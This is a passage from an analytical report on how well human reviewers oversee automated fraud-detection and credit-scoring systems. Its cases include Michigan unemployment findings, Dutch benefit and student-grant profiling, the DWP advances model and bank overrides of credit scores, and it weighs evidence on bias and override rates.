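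Staff could have caught most of the machine's errors or none of them and still produced the same error rate in their own findings, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, staff receive 1,000 flags of the same quality as the automatic findings, so 930 are wrong. They confirm all 70 genuine frauds and mistakenly confirm 63 of the wrong flags. About 47% of their findings are then wrong, although they caught 93% of the machine's errors. In the second, staff receive better flags, of which 47.5% are wrong, and confirm every one without reading it. Their findings are just as unreliable, but they caught none of the machine's errors. The agency also doesn't explain what "some level of staff involvement" meant, so it could have been anything from a proper investigation to typing in an address.

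The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the total:

| Reason | Share of reversals | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| The finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it | 7.5% | 515 |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% | 345 |
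| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging method. In the review, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Some of these 4,950 or so people may therefore have cheated, but the agency cleared them because it no longer had acceptable evidence. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the cases reviewed.

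In the averaging cases, a conscientious employee might not have helped, because averaging was the agency's own practice and applying it carefully would have produced the same wrong result as the computer's. To catch the error, the employee would have needed permission to reject the method and time to ask for payslips. About 345 findings involved no overpayment, and these are harder to excuse. A claimant who received no more than they were owed can't have committed this kind of fraud, and an employee who checked the amount should have noticed. These cases are the best sign of ratification in the figures, though they make up only about 2% of the findings reviewed.

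The comparison proves only that a fraud finding could still be very unreliable with a person somewhere in the process, and that the agency's decision in August 2015 to leave all such findings to trained staff did not guarantee better ones.

Later figures don't show whether manual review worked. From January 2020 to December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The closure rate measures how much work staff completed, not whether their decisions were correct. In nearly 80% of about 800,000 fraud investigations still open at the end of that period, the agency had made no payments. Those claimants presumably included both fraudsters and honest people waiting for their money.

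### What Dutch tax officials saw

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials got no information about why an application had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority in 2021, partly for using nationality in this way.

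An official who opened such a file knew only that the model had flagged it as risky. Without the reason, the official couldn't go straight to the childcare hours if an implausible number of them had triggered the flag, or recognise and disregard an improper reason such as the parent's nationality. The official could only ask the parent for documents and look for something wrong. The benefit's rules were complicated, so officials often found a problem, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parent couldn't prove. The tax authority then read the law so strictly that a family could lose the benefit for the entire year over a small shortfall. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

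The model selected only some of the wrongly accused families. The tax authority also investigated the customers of entire childcare agencies as a group. A parliamentary inquiry called the scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Despite this scrutiny, there seems to be no figure for how often officials cleared a family the model had flagged.

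### Two sources of bias in student grant checks

Outsiders were able to separate the model's contribution from the staff's in the Dutch student grant checks. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO, the agency that pays it, looks for students who only pretend to have moved out. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), DUO used a simple risk profile from 2012 to 2023, based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' home. Staff chose whom to investigate, and inspectors then visited students' homes and questioned neighbours.

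The non-profit Algorithm Audit found in its 2024 addendum to *Preventing Prejudice* that the profile was biased against students with a non-European migration background, even though origin was not one of its three inputs. The analysis used figures on more than 300,000 students obtained from Statistics Netherlands. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education and to those living near their parents, and both rules affected students with a non-European migration background more than others. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also concludes that students from racialised groups were more likely to be placed in the high-risk category.

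Testing whether staff added to the bias requires comparing students with similar risk scores. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent got more visits even when their risk score was low. The profile can't explain much of a difference between students with similar scores, so most of it must have arisen afterwards. Algorithm Audit concluded that manual selection had reinforced the bias. Bias therefore entered through both the profile and the manual selection, and the effects multiply. If a profile rates twice as many students from one group as high-risk, and staff are one and a half times as likely to pick a high-risk file from that group, its high-risk students get three times as many visits.

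The staff had this habit before the period under audit. According to the report that led to the government's apology, cited in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was known by 2010 that employees mainly picked vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name". Nobody changed the profile or looked into it further. A few years later, DUO also noticed a certain bias in the external inspectors' reports and apparently again did nothing about it.

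The home visit may be a third source of bias. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports a 2021 complaint from a student with a Turkish background who lived with his aunt. According to the complaint, inspectors told the aunt that they often saw fraud among people of her background, and that she should "be honest and admit that he doesn't live here". If the family's account is accurate, the inspectors had concluded that he didn't live there before they looked at the room.

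DUO lost one in four court cases over these grants. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*, 32 lawyers surveyed said that 367 (98%) of the 376 students they had defended had a migrant background. The Statistics Netherlands figures are much better evidence, because more than half of the 70 lawyers approached didn't share information and students who go to court aren't typical of everyone DUO checked.

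### How a flag becomes a debt

Suspicion became debt in much the same way in Michigan and the Netherlands. An official who receives a flag without a reason has no specific claim to test. A payslip can refute the claim that someone earned $377 in the first week of March, for example, but not the claim that a file is "high-risk". The official instead asks whether the claimant can prove that everything is in order.

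A review is much harder on claimants when they have to disprove the suspicion themselves. A student has to show that he lives in the room he rents, and a parent has to find receipts from years ago. People who don't know what made the agency suspicious can't tell which document would clear them. If the agency then treats an incomplete answer as confirmation of fraud, it has in effect presumed guilt.

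Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 900 are honest, and 40% of the honest ones can't produce the required proof in time. The agency records those 360 people as frauds along with the 100 real ones, so its flags appear to be right 46% of the time when the true figure is 10%. The reviewers may have read every page the claimants sent and judged each case with care, but the rule they applied treated missing proof as fraud. Telling reviewers and claimants the reason for the flag would help here, while training reviewers to resist automation bias wouldn't help much.

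The burden of proof can change the outcome of many cases. In Michigan's later review, the agency needed an employer's evidence to uphold a finding, and it overturned about a third of all the findings it reviewed solely because it lacked that evidence.

British benefit statistics show a milder form of the same habit. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes classes the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show the income. The National Audit Office argues in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that these are official errors. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take such income into account.

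### Britain's claim that a person always decides

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances selects requests for a caseworker to check, and DWP holds the payment until the caseworker responds. DWP calls this "the ultimate safeguard" because a person always makes the decision. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such assurances create a false sense of security. His reason is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.

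DWP protects its caseworkers' judgement better than most agencies do, by hiding the model's part in referrals and mixing in random cases. A referral is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than a file that a Dutch official knew to be among the riskiest. This doesn't help the claimant, who still has to find extra evidence without knowing what looked wrong. Claimants can appeal a refusal in the usual way, but according to DWP's official published record of the model, there is no separate process for challenging the model's part in it. The same record lists "N/A" under "required training".

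The human decision also comes too late to prevent unfair selection. For 2024–25, DWP compared how often the model referred people from different groups and how often staff then refused payment. A figure of 2 means a group's rate was twice that of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Refusal rate after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
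| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) concludes from this analysis that the model refers too many older claimants and non-UK nationals. The evidence is clear for older claimants, because the model flagged them more often and staff refused a smaller share of their referrals. It is more ambiguous for non-UK nationals. Staff refused their referrals about as often as those of UK nationals, so the flags seem to have been about equally reliable for both groups, as far as refusals can measure that. But honest non-UK nationals still went through the extra check more than twice as often as honest UK nationals.

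DWP treats the result for couples as good because their referral and refusal rates, as ratios to those of single people, are both below 1. That seems too generous. The model referred couples only slightly less often than single people, but staff refused them at about a quarter of the rate, so flags on couples were far less reliable. DWP's test missed this because it checks whether the two ratios are on the same side of 1 and ignores their size.

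Of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, DWP could test only age, because too few of the claimants flagged by the model answered the optional questions about the others. An earlier internal analysis had also found disparities related to disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

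The harm from a wrong referral is much smaller than in Michigan or the Netherlands. A referral typically delayed an honest claimant's money by one day, and anyone staff refused could apply again. A wrong refusal is more serious, because people use advances to pay bills before their first regular payment.

The model's benefits are also small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP pays out about 1.4 million advances a year. It doesn't know what the model cost, because it can't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. It also has no programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent, and its estimate of the annual loss runs from zero to £60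 million. It therefore can't say what share of the fraud its caseworkers and the model together catch.

DWP has a far bigger review programme for existing Universal Credit claims, called Targeted Case Review. Rules based on data select claims that look likely to be wrong, and thousands of agents check them. In 2024–25 they found errors in 20% of the claims, a lower rate than the 24% in the random sample DWP uses for its annual statistics. DWP says the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the targeted reviews look for larger sums. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how much the targeting adds. About 2,600 of the agents work for a contractor and aren't allowed to decide on entitlement. They gather the evidence and talk to the claimant, then pass the case to a DWP employee who has not done either of these things.

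Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in 2025–26, mostly because there was less fraud over earnings, according to the National Audit Office. The advances model deals with a different and much smaller problem, so it can't explain much of the fall.

In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. According to its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it, partly through classified information, that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. That doesn't rule out discrimination, because DUO's profile didn't include origin either and still discriminated through the distance between students and their parents.

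The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has promised to retrain the model. In July it also sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, 2026), which the Public Accounts Committee published in September.

### Amsterdam tests a model against its caseworkers

DWP compares its model with random selection. That is a weak test, because an experienced caseworker would presumably beat random selection too. Amsterdam used a stricter test for Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city compared the model with the caseworkers who had been making that choice before deciding whether to adopt it.

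*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the city's attempt to build a fair model for flagging welfare applications. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, which reduced the difference. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to flag, and the city abandoned it.

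Testing only on old data would have missed this, because the corrected model looked fair until it was used on new applicants. But even a live pilot can't show how many errors the model and the caseworkers both missed without a random sample of unflagged applications.

The pilot still allowed Amsterdam to evaluate the model before using it routinely, while DUO used its profile for more than a decade without a proper evaluation. But the pilot did not make the city's existing procedure fair. Caseworkers still chose whom to investigate, and their choices may also be biased, as those of DUO's staff were.

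## Who may override a credit score, and how often they do

Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers and kept the caseworkers, whereas lenders tend to use both models and people. A system scores the applicant, and some staff are allowed to override the score. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out which staff can do this, but finding out how often they do it requires records of their decisions.

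### Green, red and yellow in German banks

Züger and colleagues studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the rest included debt counsellors, researchers, and staff of SCHUFA and the German financial regulator.

The banks' systems combine the applicant's finances with an outside credit score and show the result as a traffic light. Front-desk staff generally approve the loan if the light is green and reject it if it is red. If it is yellow, a risk analyst reviews the application using additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

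Front-desk staff can do much less. They see the score, but when the data are clear they have no authority to decide, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the research institute that led the study. According to the study itself, they have a mandate to override recommendations. Both accounts can be true if that mandate covers only unusual cases, as the interviewees describe it.

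One adviser described parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He would never have thought the bank could offer them one, but a colleague found the application reasonable and told him to process it manually. Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension would start, but the rating system treated him as having no income.

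Neither case required much intuition. Each override accounted for an ordinary number, the size of a severance payment or the start date of a pension, which was soft information only because the form had no field for it.

Staff also override the score to reject applicants, on weaker grounds. One adviser complained that the credit department had turned down a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector, although he considered the customer sound. A financial researcher mentioned a lender that rejects an application if the employee has a bad feeling about it, even when everything looks good.

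Some staff misunderstood the system they were overriding. The adviser in the severance case called it AI, while managers explained that it follows fixed rules set by the bank. An employee who believes the system has learned from thousands of similar customers may assume it has already allowed for a severance payment, even though nobody wrote a rule for one.

These accounts come from staff describing their own work, and they probably remember the unusual applications they rescued better than the many they passed on. One credit risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions", but in the SCHUFA case the Wiesbaden court found that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. They could both be right if analysts decide freely on yellow applications and rarely overturn red ones, but the interviews don't show how many applicants get each colour.

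### A bank whose managers changed 45% of ratings

*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) uses a large US bank's records of 37,449 risk ratings it gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rates each firm on a scale from 1 (safe) to 15 (risky). A manager then reviews the firm and sets the final rating, which the bank uses in its lending decisions. These managers don't sell loans, and the bank assesses them by how much risk they take on. It assesses the loan officers who bring in customers by the number of deals.

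The managers kept the scorecard's rating in 55% of cases, chose a riskier one in 28%, and chose a safer one in 17%. The scorecard's most common rating was 9, which it gave 13,149 times. Managers kept 7,671 of these ratings, changed 3,133 to 10 or 11, and changed 1,304 to 8 or 7.

Managers are clearly not just approving whatever rating the scorecard produces, but a changed rating doesn't necessarily change a decision, since the bank may lend to firms rated 9 and 10 on much the same terms. The 45% also leaves out changes that managers can make earlier to the balance sheet figures that go into the scorecard, for instance by using the bank's own valuation of a property. The data don't show when they made such changes.

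### Why predictable judgement isn't ratification

Harding and Vasconcelos then trained four kinds of model to predict the manager's final rating. The models used the scorecard's rating, the firm's finances, its industry, and the bank's assessments of factors such as how the owners had behaved in a downturn. The best model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, matched the manager's rating in 95.9% of cases. The simplest, a form of regression, matched it in only 53.7%, slightly below the 54.8% that would have come from repeating the scorecard's rating every time.

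People whose decisions a computer can predict this well may still be using judgment. For example, a manager might always move a firm two steps towards "risky" if its owners hid their problems from the bank in the last recession. With enough examples, a model would predict those changes, but the manager would still have looked at evidence and reached a different result from the scorecard because of it.

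These managers were given the scorecard's recommendation and contradicted it in almost half of all cases. The random forest was trained later on their decisions, including their overrides, so they could not have been copying it. People are predictable whether they apply consistent standards or copy a recommendation, so telling which they are doing requires comparing their decisions with the recommendations they were given.

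The managers seem to have shared a standard. Only 14 of the 328 deviated from the model's predictions significantly more than average at the 5% level, and about 16 would be expected to do so by chance. These 14 may therefore not be unusual, although Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a small number of managers account for most of the deviations.

The model's accuracy might be well below 95.9% for new customers. Each firm appears in the data eight or nine times on average, and some appear more than 50 times. Unless the researchers kept all of a firm's ratings together when they split the data for testing, the model could in effect recognise a firm by its accounts and repeat its usual rating.

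Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without the managers, with very similar results. That goes further than their evidence, because they deliberately didn't examine whether the managers' ratings were right (the data contain only 359 defaults). A model trained to imitate managers would also reproduce their mistakes, and would need new human ratings when conditions changed.

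Managers' decisions became easier to predict over the years. The random forest, trained on each year separately, predicted them with 91.2% accuracy in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018. The researchers think the scorecard may have improved or managers may have come to rely on it more. An auditor would want to know which, because if managers relied more on a scorecard that hadn't improved, they would be drifting towards merely ratifying its results.

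### Nine million mortgage applications

American mortgage lenders run most applications through an automated underwriting system belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure a large share of the country's home loans. The system's recommendation isn't binding, and an underwriter makes the decision rather than the loan officer who deals with the customer.

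Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared recommendations with decisions in nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 10% of applicants, the systems failed to recommend 6%, and the two disagreed about 9%. From these rounded figures, one can work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 applications:

| | Lender approved | Lender refused | Total |
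|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended approval | 875 | 65 | 940 |
| System did not recommend approval | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Lenders therefore approved about 40% of the applications that failed the automated check (between a third and a half, allowing for rounding) and refused about 7% of those that passed. The overall agreement rate of 91% does not show this difference because so few applications fail.

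A lender can depart from the system's decision without thinking the system is wrong. To pass, a loan has to be both low-risk and eligible for the programme in question, so a lender can approve an ineligible loan without disputing its risk. An underwriter may also refuse an application that passed if the facts differ from those the system assessed, for example because the applicant couldn't document the income on the form or an appraiser valued the house at less than expected.

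Many lenders also add stricter rules of their own, known as *overlays*. An underwriter who refuses an applicant under an overlay departs from one rule to follow another, and may not have judged the applicant individually. Bhutta and colleagues' clearest example of individual judgement is an underwriter who overlooks a blemish in an applicant's credit history after hearing a good explanation. Their figures don't separate such cases from the rest.

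Override rates also differ by race. By the same arithmetic, lenders refused about 11% of the Black applicants whom the system had passed and about 6% of the White ones. Black applicants had lower credit scores and higher debts on average, which explains much of the difference. But Bhutta and colleagues found that Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants with similar recorded finances and the same recommendation. This gap appeared both among applications that passed the automated check and among those that failed.

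The researchers think that 2 points overstates unequal treatment, because underwriters see things that the data omit, such as an applicant's savings. As evidence, they compare large lenders. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the third of lenders that were strictest with White applicants, and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders apply tough standards to everyone on the unrecorded facts and Black applicants more often fall short of them. The evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't rule out discrimination by individual underwriters.

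### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

A lender worried about careless or biased overrides might ban them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a major European bank that did this for consumer loans. A system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule a rejection or add soft information, so their override rate was zero by design.

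They could, however, change the data and ask for a new rating. This is what one officer did with an application for €4,000 on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Customer's debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:14 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:15 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
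| 4:15 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:16 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Accepted |

The customer's debts can't have fallen to €10,000, risen to €19,000 and fallen again in under two minutes. The officer seems to have hesitated, entered a more honest figure, and gone back to a lower one when that didn't work.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so an auditor would have found a customer with debts of €10,000, a rating that met the cut-off and an officer who followed it. The researchers could see the earlier attempts because one risk management system stored them all, which the officers generally didn't know.

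The bank's officers made 442,255 scoring attempts on 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. About 35,400 applications failed on the first attempt, and roughly 5,600 of those (16%) had passed by the last. Some of the changes between attempts must have been honest corrections of typing errors or missing income.

Many were probably not, because the number of attempts per application changed with the bank's cut-off in a way that typing errors wouldn't explain. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left its officers' sales targets as they were. Applications first rated 12, which had previously passed, now failed, and the average number of attempts on them rose from 1.9 to 2.8. For applications first rated 15, which were now further from the cut-off, the average fell from 3.2 to 2.7.

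Default rates also suggest that officers were doing more than correcting mistakes. If they had only been correcting mistakes, loans with the same final rating should have defaulted about equally often, however many attempts they took. At the old cut-off rating of 14, 7.1% of loans that took one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.2% of those that took more. At the new cut-off, the figures were 7.8% and 10.1%. The difference was significant only at the cut-off rating, where a small change in the data can determine whether the bank makes the loan. Defaults were also higher when officers had lowered a customer's recorded debts or costs, which is easier than inventing income because leaving out a debt requires no document.

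The officers' pay gave them a reason to do this. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms but not on whether customers repaid, and the bank ranked them at least weekly. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), calls the manipulation widespread. Manipulation may be less common at a bank that pays staff differently, such as the one where rating managers answer for risk and have no sales targets.

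The officers at this bank approved applicants whom the machine had rejected. They gave no reasons, and the record showed them agreeing with the machine in every case.

### High-side and low-side overrides

Lenders and their supervisors distinguish two kinds of override. In a *low-side override*, the lender approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off. In a *high-side override*, the lender refuses an applicant who meets it. Among the 1,000 typical mortgage applications, there were at most 25 low-side and 65 high-side overrides.

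The EU capital rules mentioned earlier require banks that use their own rating models to document every override and the person responsible, then analyse how the loans performed. This works fairly well for low-side overrides, because each one produces a loan that the customer either repays or doesn't. A high-side override produces no loan, so the bank can't tell from its default figures whether an underwriter is turning away good customers on a hunch.

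A lender can still check high-side overrides by their reasons. A colleague can verify a specific reason, such as an employer's denial that the applicant worked there. A past loss in the applicant's sector is a weaker reason, because it would apply to every firm in that sector, including those the bank accepted. Comparing refusals between colleagues and between groups of applicants also helps, though as the mortgage study shows, part of any gap may come from facts that nobody recorded.

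Each of the two rates should be calculated as a share of the applications in which that kind of override was possible. Low-side overrides made up about 40% of the applications in which one was possible, but only 2.5% of all the mortgage applications. If the 40% share rose sharply, the cut-off would do little to screen out low-scoring applicants.

None of this would have caught the officer who made five attempts, whose bank could truthfully have reported no overrides on either side. To find such cases, a supervisor would need timestamped copies of every version of the data that staff entered, and would look for applications that passed only after a quick change to the customer's debts.

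### When a refused applicant asks for a person

In the German process, only applications that get a yellow light go automatically to a risk analyst. An applicant who gets a red light and asks for a person will probably speak to front-desk staff, who can explain the result or correct a wrong entry but can't overrule a clear refusal. To honour applicants' new right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, a bank organised this way would have to pass the request to someone who can approve the loan.

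For many online applicants, the request may be the first chance to mention what the form left out. A banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues that online applications have no free-text field for information the bank didn't ask about. The man with the severance payment, by contrast, had an adviser who knew about it.

It is unclear how often such a request changes the result. The German interviews took place before the new right applied, and the three studies of lenders' records cover the lenders' own decisions and don't follow people who came back after a refusal. So none of these sources shows how many refused applicants ask for a person, who answers them, or how many then get the loan.

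The mortgage figures give at most a rough idea of how often reviewers reverse automated refusals. Underwriters approved about 40% of the applications that failed the automated check, so a person with authority and a fuller file may well reach a different result. But those applicants had already got past an early conversation in which lenders may discourage people with poor prospects, and the underwriters were deciding for the first time. An employee who reviews a refusal the bank has already sent may be more reluctant to reverse it.

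## Whether overriding a credit score improves the decision

Lenders override their scoring systems often enough that it matters whether the decisions improve. Researchers have asked whether a person or a model decides better when each works alone and, separately, whether a person who sees the model's recommendation improves on it.

Suppose a model and a loan officer judge the same 100 applications. The model makes 12 mistakes and the officer makes 15, including seven that both make. They disagree about 13 applications, and the officer is right about five of those. If she overrode the model only in those five, seven mistakes would remain. If she overrode it in all 13, there would be 15, as if she had decided alone. An officer who makes more mistakes than the model can therefore still improve its decisions if she can tell when to override it.

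### Two million applications for car loans

The best comparison of people with a model comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the US. From 2013, it randomly sent half its applications to a model and half to human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the model's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Each application went to only one of the two, so the experiment did not test human overrides of the model.

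In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported that loans approved by human underwriters earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and that the model's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 235 of every 1,000 loans the underwriters approved ended in default, compared with about 219 of every 1,000 the model approved. The model also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for some of its extra profit.

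People did about as well as the model on simple, low-risk loans. The model's advantage was largest on complex loans, meaning those whose defaults were hardest to predict from past data. It was 4.2 points of profit for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income, and 1.8 points for everyone else. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since experienced underwriters are supposed to notice things in a thin or messy file that the model can't.

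The underwriters' pay was probably part of the reason. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, reports that they earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. Because the lender competed for each loan, underwriters had a reason to offer good terms. Risky borrowers needed an exception and had to pay more interest if their loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit. In this group, the model's loans were 7.5 points more profitable and 8 points less likely to default within three years.

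Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If so, the gap on those loans would be further evidence of bad incentives rather than evidence that people analyse difficult cases poorly. She suggests checking whether the clustering below 125% is stronger among complex loans.

The underwriters also had a cruder tool than the model. Their guideline sorted borrowers into risk tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The model was a regression equation that weighed each risk factor directly, according to Jansen and colleagues' online appendix. The underwriters might have priced loans better with the same equation.

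The study's main weakness is that the lender randomised applications, but the results cover only those that became loans. Only about 140,000 of the 2 million did, because the lender had to approve the applicant and then beat rival offers. The underwriters' lower rates may have attracted different customers from the model's. Indarte would have liked data on rejected applicants too, partly to check the randomisation. Many loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit, but the model had a similar advantage among finished loans.

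### A slider for trade credit

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people get more freedom to depart from a model. They worked with Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers for suppliers who sell goods on credit. The platform's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends how much credit to allow.

The experiment covered 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 of their customers. A random half of the suppliers got a slider for moving the recommended credit line up or down, with an instruction to use it "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the platform's recommendation. Both groups could lend more or less than the recommended amount. After the slider was introduced, the slider group's departures from the recommendation grew by 18% more than the other group's.

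Suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers, but the difference came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that were on social media. The researchers conclude that the model already picks up much of what a supplier would once have learned from dealing with a customer.

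When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risks, but their sales orders also grew more. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payment to win a large customer, whereas the platform's model was trained only to predict payment.

This experiment compares more discretion with less, so it can't show how suppliers would have done if the platform had set every credit line itself. It was also fairly short. Later credit scores are a weaker outcome measure than later payments, because a supplier who raises a credit line before the score improves has partly just predicted the scoring model's output. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board, but the finding that people improve on the platform's model mainly for the most obscure firms doesn't obviously promote its new slider.

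### Overrides that come at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with loan evaluators. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied across these four conditions.

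Lu explained the result in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually right, and the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons didn't make them disagree with it much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree.

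The officer in the earlier example disagrees with the model about 13 applications and is right about five. Suppose she overrides it six times. If she is right in two of those cases and wrong in four, the number of mistakes rises from 12 to 14. If the model's reasons help her override it in all five cases where she is right and only one where she is wrong, the number falls to 8, though her override rate is still 6%.

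According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators were better at judging when to disagree with the algorithm if its reasons contradicted its recommendation. For example, it might recommend refusing someone while listing a steady income and a clean repayment history among its main reasons. Evaluators who generally weighed applications differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this didn't improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

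The online retailer's fraud analysts, by contrast, did no better with real explanations than with random ones. Perhaps the loan algorithm's mistakes left visible contradictions in its reasons more often than the fraud model's did, but neither experiment tested this.

Lu also says that the teamwork reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The reduction in wrongful rejections is the harder part to establish, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

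Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators did best when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. That combination also reduced gender bias. The two papers' designs are so similar that they may draw on the same experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

### A Chinese lender that brought its officers back

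At a lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided on small business loans until 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24%, it could no longer charge risky customers enough to cover their risk, and competition was pushing it towards businesses that are harder to judge from data. It therefore hired experienced officers to make the final decision.

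*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation but has to write down why.

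The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, so these officers were not just following its recommendations. They also lent more than it suggested (about ¥162,000 on average instead of ¥127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and for longer terms.

It is much less clear whether the officers made better decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that officers increased profit by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent, but reduced it in about 43% of cases.

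This small average depends partly on the researchers' assumption that loans the AI would have refused carry the average interest rate on the previous month's loans. Under that assumption, the AI's average rate is 16.4%, compared with the 18.2% it actually recommended, which makes its loans look less profitable and the officers look better. The difference in profit is statistically significant, but the significance test doesn't account for uncertainty about the assumed rate. It is safest to conclude that the officers' average effect was close to zero and could be positive or negative.

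### What the profit figure leaves out

Nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the AI, so Chen and colleagues had to construct that profit. They give this example of a loan that both the AI and the officer approved:

| | Officer | AI |
|---|---|---|
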